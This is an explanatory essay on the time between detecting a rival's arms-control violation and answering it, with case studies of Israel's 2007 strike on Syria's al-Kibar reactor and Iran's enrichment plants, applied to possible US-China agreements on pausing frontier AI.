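# Delays between detecting a rival's violation and acting against it

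## What has to happen between a violation and an effective answer?

States agree on limits to their weapons, and sometimes a government declares on its own that it will not let a rival build a particular thing. In either case, inspectors, satellite analysts and spies have to find out whether the rival has violated the limit, and political leaders, with the forces and officials under them, have to respond. The response can take a long time. In 2007 Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor about six months after learning of it. Iran went on enriching uranium for years after outsiders had exposed its main nuclear sites. Such delays would also matter in any deal under which the United States and China held back their most powerful AI projects, because each would rely on its ability to answer the other's cheating in time.

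In 1961, the strategist Fred Iklé asked "After detection, what?" A year later, Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, wrote that inspection finds a violation so that the victim can seek redress, and that it deters violations because reprisals may follow. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, judged that enforcement is both harder and more important than verification for a world without nuclear weapons.

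### The chain of stages

From the first day of a violation to the day an answer works, events run roughly in this order:

1. The violation starts. A state pours the foundations of a hidden reactor, takes plutonium out of a guarded store, or begins to train an AI model above an agreed size.
2. Evidence appears. A satellite passes over, an inspector finds a broken seal, an employee talks.
3. Analysts confirm it, which usually means finding a second source and ruling out innocent explanations.
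4. Leaders decide whether to act, and how.
5. Forces or officials prepare. Pilots rehearse, lawyers draft sanctions, diplomats sound out allies.
6. Somebody carries the measure out.
7. The measure takes effect. A bomb works at once; sanctions can take years to hurt.

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other side has credible evidence of it. Response time runs from then until the counter-measure takes effect, and includes the time analysts spend confirming the violation.

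The first evidence of a violation is seldom conclusive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, formally classifies such ambiguous signs as "anomalies". The 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary gives examples such as a state refusing inspectors access, a seal showing signs of tampering, or records failing to account for roughly enough material to make a bomb. Any of these may or may not result from cheating. The agency also usually accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 5% in its statistical tests for missing material, so an alarm can occur when no material has been taken.

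Suppose a satellite photographs an odd building in January, an analyst recognises it as a reactor in March, a second source confirms this in June, and aircraft destroy it in September. The response took eight, six or three months, depending on whether we count from the photograph, the recognition or the confirmation. A later starting point shortens the response time and lengthens the detection time by the same amount, so the total does not change. A government that wants to look decisive will count from June, while its critics will count from January. March best fits the definition above because by then the state held evidence that a competent official would take seriously, even if few leaders would have gone to war over it. Comparisons between cases have to use this same starting point, because otherwise differences in response time may reflect only how it was counted.

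American officials made similar distinctions while negotiating START, the treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. A 1989 US government assessment, cited in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Analysts can be certain that a violation has happened and still disagree about whether it warrants a response.

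### The basic condition

Breakout means leaving the agreed limits, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage that the rival can no longer undo. Breakout time is the time from the start of the violation until that point. An answer comes in time only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Take an invented agreement under which a cheater needs 12 months to put its gain beyond reach.

| Case | Detection time | Response time | Total | Result |
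|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months | 3 months to spare |
| Perfect detection, slow response | 0 | 14 months | 14 months | 2 months too late |
| Poor detection, instant response | 13 months | 0 | 13 months | 1 month too late |
| Late detection, fast response | 9 months | 1 month | 10 months | 2 months to spare |

In the second case, inspectors detect the violation immediately, but the agreement still fails because the response alone takes longer than the breakout. Better satellites would not help. In the third case, the bombers are ready to take off at once, but their crews don't receive a target until the thirteenth month. The last case shows that mediocre monitoring can be good enough for a state that acts quickly.

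In this sum, a month saved on detection helps as much as a month saved on response. But response time also determines how good the monitoring has to be. The response window starts when breakout begins and lasts for the breakout time minus the response time. A violation has to be found within that window to be answered in time. If breakout takes twelve months, the window is seven months with a response time of five months and two months with a response time of ten. With a response time of fourteen months, there is no window.

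Gan, an economist, applies the same condition to a pause in AI development. Two countries stop advancing, the one that is behind secretly starts again, and the leader stays stopped until it has noticed (a delay D) and restarted its own work (a delay ℓ). To stay ahead, the leader needs D + ℓ to be shorter than the time the follower takes to catch up while the leader is stopped. If the pause ends before D + ℓ has passed, the leader restarts on schedule, so it is exposed for either D + ℓ or the time that was left in the pause when the follower restarted, whichever is shorter.

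In Gan's model, breakout time can shrink even while everyone complies. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power to use. In the worked example, the follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. After one year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. A rule that allows a year for detection therefore works on the first day of such a pause but fails later. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months afterwards, the leader has detected the violation within the year allowed, but the follower has already caught up.

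These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example sets ℓ to zero, which assumes that a government restarts on the day it learns of the violation. Any real response time reduces the months left for detection by the same amount.

### Timely warning in nuclear safeguards

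Nuclear policymakers have used the same reasoning for decades and put numbers on part of it. They worry about diversion, in which a state takes plutonium or uranium out of peaceful use and turns it into a bomb.

The phrase "timely warning" became American law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, traces its history. When a partner country wants to reprocess fuel of American origin to extract the plutonium, the US Secretary of Energy must give the most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of the time the country could make a bomb from the diverted material. Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor, thought no part of the bill was more significant for preventing proliferation. The standard was meant to leave some chance to respond, and Congress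 had in mind a country that already had usable material in storage and that a sudden political shock might push to build a bomb.

Officials soon disagreed about what counts as warning. Leonard Weiss, who worked for Glenn, read the standard as essentially a technical question of how long conversion takes and how soon anyone would know. The Reagan administration took a looser view in its 1987 agreement with Japan, which gave 30 years' advance consent to reprocessing. It also counted Japan's industrial and scientific capabilities and political and trade indicators. Greenberg objects that the Secretary must already consider the general risk of proliferation under the law, so a warning test based on the same factors would add nothing. That seems right. A friendly government may be less likely to cheat, but its friendliness would not lengthen the conversion time if it did. The General Accounting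 Office, which audits the government for Congress, also found in 1988 that nobody could be confident that conversion times, safeguards and political relations would all still allow timely warning over thirty years. This is an earlier example of Gan's moving clock. The Senate still let the agreement through, rejecting a motion to disapprove it by 53 votes to 30.

The IAEA promises something weaker, which it calls timely detection. It judges timeliness against conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times as the 2001 edition. The 2001 edition also lists the agency's timeliness goals, which are target detection times that determine how often inspectors visit. In the table below, highly enriched uranium means uranium in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up at least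 20%.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated (used) fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

In every row, the detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. A state that began with plutonium metal could have its bomb parts ready about three weeks before the agency's deadline for noticing. The definitions of detection time also leave no time for a response. The 2001 edition says it should roughly match conversion time, and the 2022 edition describes it as the time available for detection, for instance from the diversion to the end of the path.

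The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and a real violator would probably need longer. They assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes and has built all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. The agency's stated aim is to deter states through the risk of early detection, which does not require it to detect every violation before a weapon is finished. Even so, no time was set aside for a response, and any that remains comes from the pessimistic assumptions. Specialists never agreed on how much time there should be. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) found a wide range of views on how to define timeliness, how much of it safeguards need, and whether effort should go into speed or sensitivity.

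The goals also apply only to material that inspectors know about. Monthly visits to a declared building do not shorten detection time at an undeclared one. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a large covert weapons programme, some of it close to sites under IAEA safeguards. A year later, the agency found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts how these discoveries exposed the limits of the safeguards system.

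### Agreements that leave AI sites exposed

An exposure agreement is a deal in which rivals keep their large AI data centres, which hold thousands of specialised chips, visible and vulnerable so that each can stop the other's project. Visibility keeps detection time short, and vulnerability keeps response time short. Hardening means protecting a site against attack or shutdown, for instance by burying it or spreading it over many places. Both methods make a response slower or impossible, and spreading a site out also makes its parts harder to find. A state that hardens its sites therefore leaves its rival less time to act, even before it has trained anything forbidden.

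No such agreement is in force. At their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), who reported these steps for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, wrote that the meeting had produced no major breakthroughs. The official wording from both governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to exchanging views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed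 to keep humans in charge of military AI*. None of these steps gives either side access to the other's data centres. On September 8, Bessent had also dismissed the idea of a pause "because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

Proposals for verified restraint would let each side see what the other is doing. Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the two powers agree in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. As Gan summarises it, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would cap the amount of computation in a training run, track AI chips and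 check their use. The paper considers this technically sufficient today but expects advances in AI to weaken it. Proposals that also make each side vulnerable to the other come closest to an exposure agreement. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival AI project that threatens dominance. Under mutual assured compute destruction (MACD), each of two rivals could disable the other's new AI chips if their deal collapsed.

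Even the means of detecting a violation still have to be developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and espionage. Inspectors would have to confirm what known data centres are doing and establish that there are no hidden ones. In Iraq, the IAEA missed hidden nuclear facilities. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do both. The methods that rely on people could start soon, with uncertain results, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

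The response half varies even more between proposals. In Gan's model, the wronged state responds by restarting its own research, on its own soil and with its own chips. Under MAIM, it has to damage a nuclear-armed rival's property. Nobody has yet tried either response against an AI project, so evidence on how long governments take to act must come from older cases, most of them nuclear.

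## Why did six months pass before Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007?

In early March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, searched the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman while he was out. Othman headed Syria's Atomic Energy Commission and was in the city for an IAEA board meeting. The agents copied about three dozen colour photographs from his computer. They showed the inside of a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, that housed a nuclear reactor of North Korean design. Syria's agreement with the IAEA required it to report any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, but it had not reported this one.

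*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reconstructs the affair from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. By its account, Mossad director Meir Dagan showed the findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on March 8. The delay starts on that date because any competent official would have taken the photographs among those findings seriously. Israel bombed the reactor shortly after midnight on September 6, 182 days later.

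| Stage | Dates in 2007 | Days | Share | What filled the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel keeps the news to itself | March 8 – April 18 | 41 | 23% | Secret briefings of Israeli leaders |
| Washington checks and decides | April 18 – July 13 | 86 | 47% | Verification, then debate over options |
| Israel goes ahead alone | July 13 – September 6 | 55 | 30% | Cabinet debate, military planning, preparation for war |

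Nearly half the time went on waiting for an answer from a country that then took no part in the attack.

### The deadline

Olmert wanted to destroy the al-Kibar reactor before its operators loaded the fuel and started the chain reaction (before it went "hot"), because bombing it after that could throw radioactive material into the Euphrates, which runs 900 yards from the site and on into Iraq.

Estimates of when the reactor would start differ by several months. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials said that the pump house and the pipeline from the river looked complete from outside by early August 2007. The reactor could have started at any time after that, they said, although weeks or months of testing were likely. According to Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in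 2007*, the Israeli military later put the planned start at the end of 2007. These estimates gave Olmert roughly five to ten months from March 8, and he took six to act. If the earlier estimate was right, the reactor could have been running for a month when Israel bombed it.

### Forty-one days before telling Washington

Olmert pledged early on to destroy the reactor, then spent the next weeks secretly briefing others. He met Israel's former prime ministers one at a time at his residence. From late March, the defence minister, the military chief of staff and the intelligence chiefs met most Fridays, and each signed a secrecy agreement. On April 18, Defence Minister Amir Peretz told the visiting US defense secretary, Robert Gates, about the reactor.

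Dagan then took the photographs to Washington, probably in April. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalled an April meeting in an interview for Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, and the Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) also gives April. But Elliott Abrams, who handled the Middle East as a deputy national security adviser, placed the visit in mid-May in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013). The difference does not affect the count of days, because Gates already knew by the time of the visit.

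Israel could have bombed the reactor without consulting the United States, as Prime Minister Menachem Begin did with Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of Yaakov Katz's book on the Syrian strike, recounts that the Reagan administration responded to the Osirak bombing by holding back four F-16 fighters and supporting a UN resolution against Israel. Another reason to consult was that Olmert hoped the Americans would bomb the Syrian reactor themselves, which he thought would also frighten Iran. Dagan knew little about the North Korean side of the deal and wanted the CIA to provide the missing information.

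Consultation took time and also made the secret harder to keep. According to Doran, around 2,000 people knew about the reactor by the time of the attack, and a leak by any one of them could have warned Syria.

### Eighty-six days waiting for Bush

President George W. Bush ordered his intelligence chiefs to be sure of their findings and to prevent leaks. CIA director Michael Hayden noticed that these orders conflicted, since being sure meant showing the material to more people. Officials checked the evidence thoroughly because they remembered the false reports of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

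CIA specialists first checked the photographs for signs of tampering. They doubted the writing on a truck in one picture but found the rest authentic. Next they matched windows, doors and holes in the walls against American satellite images, and built a three-dimensional computer model of the site. Imagery analysts at another agency, nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an outside specialist all agreed that the building was a reactor. Finally, Hayden gave the evidence to a "red team" of analysts who were new to the case and asked them to argue that the building was something else. They concluded that if it was not a reactor, it was a fake one.

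Verification was complete by June 17, 60 days after Peretz spoke to Gates. Officials had drafted policy options at the same time, so verification did not delay the planning. They spent the last 26 days before Bush's answer deciding how to respond to facts that none of them disputed.

The CIA's low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme shaped that decision. The agency had found no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium and no team working on a warhead. At the White House on June 17, Hayden told Bush and his senior advisers that the CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear matters for about a decade. It had medium confidence that North Koreans had helped to build this reactor.

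The CIA's "low confidence" label described how little direct evidence it had that the reactor was for weapons. Officials explained in the 2008 briefing that they had told Bush they believed it was, because they could see no other use for it. This distinction between belief and evidence made little political difference. Bush told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program." According to Abrams, Bush also expected the words "low confidence" to leak after any American raid.

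Participants still disagree about how the CIA used the phrase. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had framed his findings to discourage a strike. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who had all taken part in the deliberations, rejected Woodward's account of them as "revisionist and misleading" in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, raised a more basic objection in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011). He could not see why the failure to find a reprocessing plant had reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where it was.

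Bush had other reasons to hold back. American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had lost faith in Israel's military judgement during its inconclusive 2006 war in Lebanon, and she feared a strike would start a wider war. CIA analysts predicted that President Bashar al-Assad would retaliate, reasoning that he could not risk another humiliation after Syria's forced withdrawal from Lebanon in 2005. Dagan thought Assad would not respond as long as Israel kept quiet and let him pretend nothing had happened. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American attack, but nobody raised a hand when Bush asked whether anyone agreed with Cheney.

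On July 12 Bush chose diplomacy, but accounts of the plan differ. In Makovsky's version, an envoy would deliver an ultimatum to Assad, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would oversee the dismantling of the reactor. Abrams describes a dramatic disclosure to the IAEA's board, a demand for inspections and then an appeal to the Security Council. In both accounts, the plan kept military force in reserve.

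The Israelis, and several of the Americans, expected Assad to respond to diplomacy by stalling until the reactor was running. They also doubted that bombing would still be possible after diplomacy, because once Syria knew that its secret was out, it could bring in anti-aircraft weapons or, in Abrams's example, put a kindergarten next to the reactor. Hayden favoured a threat with a deadline of days or weeks, which would have limited the stalling, but he thought Assad could use that time to take some of the 7,000 Americans in Syria hostage.

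Bush called Olmert on July 13. Olmert replied at once that he could not accept the plan and that Israel would act. According to Doran, Bush said, "We will not get in your way."

Sources disagree on the date of the call in which Bush refused, but July 13 is by far the best supported. Abrams gives that date in his own article, three days before a presidential speech on the Middle East, and remembers sitting in the Oval Office during the call. Makovsky also gives July 13. Doran puts the call in early July, while Shoval and Limor (2018), in *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site*, put it in late July. The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* puts it on September 6, the day of the strike, but that version rests on a television report of what Abrams had said, and Bush was in Australia that day. A call in late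 July would move about two weeks from the last stage to the middle one and leave the total at 182 days.

### Fifty-five days to the strike

Israel had begun to prepare before Bush gave his answer. In June a special-operations unit got within a mile of the site, photographed it and brought back soil samples. After the refusal, planners weighed a large air raid, a smaller one and a ground attack. They preferred a small attack because they too thought Assad would keep quiet if he could deny that anything had happened. In case they were wrong, the army bought equipment and stepped up training, claiming that it was fixing the faults exposed in Lebanon. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, worried that the real reason would come out before the army was ready for war.

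Most of the political argument was between Olmert and Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and army chief who had replaced Peretz in June. Barak wanted to delay because, he said, the northern command needed time to prepare for Syrian retaliation. He also disputed that Israel had to strike before the reactor started, arguing that a careful attack soon afterwards would not contaminate the Euphrates. If he was right, Israel had more time than Olmert believed, but it struck before the reactor started and so never tested the claim. Olmert suspected Barak of hoping that an official inquiry into the Lebanon war, due to report around the end of the year, would bring Olmert down and leave Barak to lead the operation. Barak told Katz that Olmert was set on attacking and took little interest in the details.

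Israel's security cabinet had to approve any action that might start a war, and it met about half a dozen times over five weeks. On September 5 it voted to strike, with one minister abstaining, and left the timing to Olmert, Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni. Ashkenazi recommended striking that night, and the three agreed. According to Abrams, Israel struck when it did because news of the reactor was about to leak.

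According to the Israeli military, eight F-15s took off at 10:30 p.m. and returned four hours later. Makovsky, writing before Israel had confirmed the raid, described a mixed force that left just before midnight and bombed the reactor between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m. In either account, the flight took less than a thousandth of the 182 days.

Without the 86 days in Washington, the other stages add up to 96 days, or about three months. Skipping the wait for Bush would have saved less than 86 days, however, because Israel did some of its preparation during that time. Israel was also not trying to strike as early as it could. Shoval and Limor report that Israeli leaders let the pace of construction determine the date of the attack. Israel therefore took six months when it thought it had about that long. It might have moved faster against a closer deadline, though Ashkenazi's worry suggests that its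 army would then have been less ready for war.

### The years before the photographs

Officials said in the 2008 briefing that construction had probably started in 2001. In the table below, the violation begins in mid-2001, and breakout is complete when the reactor could start operating.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Detection time, to March 8, 2007 | 68 months |
| Response time, to September 6, 2007 | 6 months |
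| Total | 74 months |
| Breakout time, if the reactor could start in early August 2007 | 73 months |
| Breakout time, if it could start only at the end of 2007 | 78 months |

Israel took about eleven times as long to detect the reactor as it did to bomb it after detection. The strike came a month after the earlier estimate of when the reactor would start operating and four months before the later one. If the earlier estimate was right, Israel was lucky that Syria had not yet switched the reactor on.

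The United States and Israel had both picked up hints for years. American agencies had signs of contact between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists by 2001, and by 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in the region where the reactor was later found. A search of satellite images then turned up a large building that analysts could not explain and labelled "enigmatic". Hayden's notes date its discovery to 2004, the briefing to 2005 or 2006, and the U.S. State Department's *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable to American embassies, to the autumn of 2006. Israel had information about foreign experts at the site from late 2004 and suspected a nuclear programme by 2006, but the Mossad's first operations to find one produced nothing. Many Israeli intelligence officers thought the search wasted effort that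 should have gone into Iran.

Syria had hidden the reactor well. Builders put it in a canyon and hid its recognizable outline with thin walls and a false roof. No power lines led out of it, and none of the large ventilation and cooling equipment that analysts would expect was visible from above. The general in charge sent his orders by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes. Even the Syrian army's chief of staff did not know what the building was.

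An unexplained building is not credible evidence of a reactor, so the time from the first "enigmatic" label to when such evidence emerged counts as detection. Counting from that label instead would make the response time roughly one to three years.

By these figures, detection caused more delay than response, at least for a secret building in a country where inspectors did not know to look. An instant response would have saved six months, but recognising the reactor in 2005 would have saved more than a year. Once Olmert had the photographs, though, whether Israel acted in time depended on the speed of the response. Five to ten months remained, and Bush's plan could easily have taken all of them.

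Earlier detection might not have led to an earlier strike. Israel timed its attack by the progress of construction, so with more warning it might have just waited longer. The evidence in 2005 would also have been far weaker. President Bush hesitated over "low confidence" even when he had pictures from inside the reactor, so he was very unlikely to have acted on a satellite image of a plain building.

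Most of the delay at al-Kibar was years of searching. An exposure agreement should cut those years and leave something like the six months between detection and the strike. Even those six months were quick, because Israel could destroy an unfinished building above ground in one night and was willing to do so without its main ally.

### What the inspectors found, and when

The United States kept its intelligence from the IAEA until April 2008, seven months after the strike. Officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had wanted to avoid provoking Syria into retaliating. By the time Washington shared the intelligence, the Syrians had blown up the ruins, buried them and put a new building on top.

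Syria let inspectors visit for one day in June 2008. They found particles of man-made uranium, and in 2009 they also reported graphite, a material used in reactors of this type. Syria denied the allegations and refused access to three other sites. On June 9, 2011, more than three years after the American briefing and 45 months after the bombing, the agency found Syria in breach of its obligations for failing to declare a reactor. It still said only that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

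This supports the Israeli fear of stalling, though not completely. Under Bush's plan, inspectors would have asked to see an intact building while Syria faced a threat of force. In 2008 they were looking for traces under a cleared site, and Syria would face few consequences if it refused. The plan might have worked faster than the real inspection, but it had to work within months, and even a third of the time the IAEA took would have been too long.

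Conclusive evidence came only after Assad fell in late 2024 and the new government opened the sites. In September 2025, the IAEA reported uranium particles from one of three related locations (Arms Control Association, 2025). By a year later, excavation at al-Kibar had uncovered the cooling system, and the agency confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the reactor had lacked only its fuel (The Brussels Times, *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons*, 2026).

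The agency also found much of what the CIA had been unable to find in 2007. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) lists a fuel fabrication plant and a location connected with "planned reprocessing activities." Lewis had been right to suspect that the missing parts might be hidden. However, plans for reprocessing do not mean that a plant was finished, and the inspectors did not report any work on a warhead. Grossi said that the reactor's design was very efficient at making material for weapons but that "intentions cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

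The 2007 strike destroyed the reactor but left untouched a stock of natural uranium metal at a site that Syria had never declared. The IAEA learned of the site only when Syria's new government wrote to it on July 17, 2026. Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and they counted about 73 tonnes. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that 55 tonnes of it were fuel rods.

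## Why did Iran's exposed nuclear sites go unanswered for years?

Outsiders exposed Iran's first uranium enrichment plant before it began operating, but almost 23 years passed before anyone bombed it. By contrast, Israel found Syria's reactor late and destroyed it within six months.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, above the 0.7% found in nature. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Most power reactors need 3–5% and bombs about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran could therefore describe each plant as civilian, and it has always said its programme is peaceful.

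Governments did respond in those years, with inspections, talks, sanctions and sabotage, but none of these measures destroyed or permanently closed an enrichment plant before June 2025.

### Natanz: 52 months to the first sanctions

On August 14, 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, in central Iran. In September, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an Iranian vice president whether the country was building a large underground facility there, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Because the IAEA took the claim seriously within weeks, the response time starts in August 2002.

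| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Exiles disclose Natanz | August 14, 2002 | – |
| ElBaradei visits the site | February 21, 2003 | 191 |
| The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance | September 24, 2005 | 946 |
| The board reports Iran to the UN Security Council | February 4, 2006 | 133 |
| The Council imposes its first sanctions | December 23, 2006 | 322 |

The whole sequence took 1,592 days, almost nine times as long as Israel took over al-Kibar.

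ElBaradei had planned to visit Iran in December 2002, but the trip slipped to February, according to *In Iran, IAEA chief sees uranium enrichment facility under construction* (2003). He found a pilot plant almost ready to run and a larger plant under construction. Iran planned about 1,000 centrifuges for the first and more than 50,000 for the second. An American official said the inspectors were "taken aback" by how far the work had gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

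Building Natanz in secret did not clearly break Iran's agreement with the IAEA. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes the original rule, under which a state normally had to describe a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran accepted the stricter rule, the one Syria later broke, only during ElBaradei's visit. Iran had clearly breached its agreement, however, by importing uranium in 1991 without reporting it and by carrying out undeclared experiments with enrichment and plutonium.

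A second report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), documented these breaches on November 10, 2003. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 based on failures that inspectors had already described in 2003, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the 22-month delay.

A bargain explains most of the delay. In October 2003, Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and in return the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council. A second deal, in November 2004, extended the suspension. In August 2005, Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium concentrate into gas for centrifuges. The board passed a resolution that month but did not refer Iran to the Security Council because of concerns that a referral would only harden Iran's position, as PBS's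 *Nuclear Agency Raises ‘Serious Concern’ Over Iran* (2005) reported.

The finding (IAEA, 2005) passed in September by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but it set no date for the referral (RFE/RL, 2005). Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz in January 2006. On February 4 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council. Syria, which was secretly building its own reactor, was one of the three that voted against.

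The Security Council then asked Iran in March to stop enriching uranium, ordered it to stop in July and imposed sanctions in December. Russia and China, which can veto any resolution, bargained over the wording at each stage. The sanctions banned trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of ten organisations and twelve people.

The length of the delay is a poor measure of the harm it did. Iran's enrichment work made no progress during much of the longest interval, the 946 days before the finding. It advanced fastest after the formal response had begun. In April 2006 Iran announced that a group of 164 centrifuges had enriched uranium to 3.5%, and by December it had a second group running. It had almost 3,000 centrifuges in place a year later and about 19,000 by late 2013. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States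 and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months.

The referral also reduced what inspectors could see. Since December 2003, Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access well beyond a country's declared sites. Iran stopped applying it in February 2006, the month of the referral.

### Fordow: the plant inside the mountain

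On September 25, 2009, President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had sent the IAEA a short letter about it four days earlier. American officials believed Iran had written because it had learned that the plant had been discovered.

Western intelligence agencies had watched the site for years. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, later said suspicions began in 2006. On the day of the announcement, officials told reporters that they had waited for strong evidence that the tunnels were for enrichment, which they did not have until early 2009. An early disclosure would also have let Iran give the tunnels another purpose and start again elsewhere. The years from 2006 to early 2009 therefore count as detection time. After that, the allies kept a usable finding secret for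 perhaps eight months.

Iran gained little enriched uranium from that silence. Inspectors reached Fordow a month after the announcement and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges. Iran did not enrich anything there until December 2011. Governments had therefore identified the plant more than two years before it produced anything, a far better record of detection than they had in Syria, but by then the plant was already under the mountain.

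Iran told the IAEA in October 2009 that it had built Fordow because of growing threats of military attack against sites including Natanz. This explanation conveniently made a secret plant sound defensive. American officials pointed out that about 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. Both accounts can be true. Years of threats against Natanz without an attack gave Iran a reason to bury its next plant and time to do so.

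Fordow's halls lie under roughly 80 metres of rock, too deep for any bomb Israel had. In early 2012 Defence Minister Ehud Barak, who had argued for delay over Syria, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli attack would no longer work. The United States could wait longer because its heavier bombs could still threaten the plant.

Even the Americans needed years to prepare. In June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a defence analyst saw images of the construction at Fordow in 2009 and then studied this one target with a colleague for more than 15 years. They concluded that no existing American weapon could destroy it, and worked with industry on the GBU-57, a 13.6-tonne bomb for deeply buried targets. Only the B-2 bomber carries it. On June 22, 2025, almost 16 years after Obama's announcement, B-2s dropped twelve of these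 bombs on Fordow.

### June 2025: a one-day gap

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Israel attacked the next day, and nine days later the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Counted from this second finding, the delay before the first military response was one day.

But the finding did not cause the attack. It concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places, many of them connected with work done decades earlier. Israel's stated reason was that Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", in the words of a parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). The worry was uranium enriched to 60%, which takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach bomb grade. Earlier that month Rafael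 Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had expressed alarm that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, UN News (2025) reported. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

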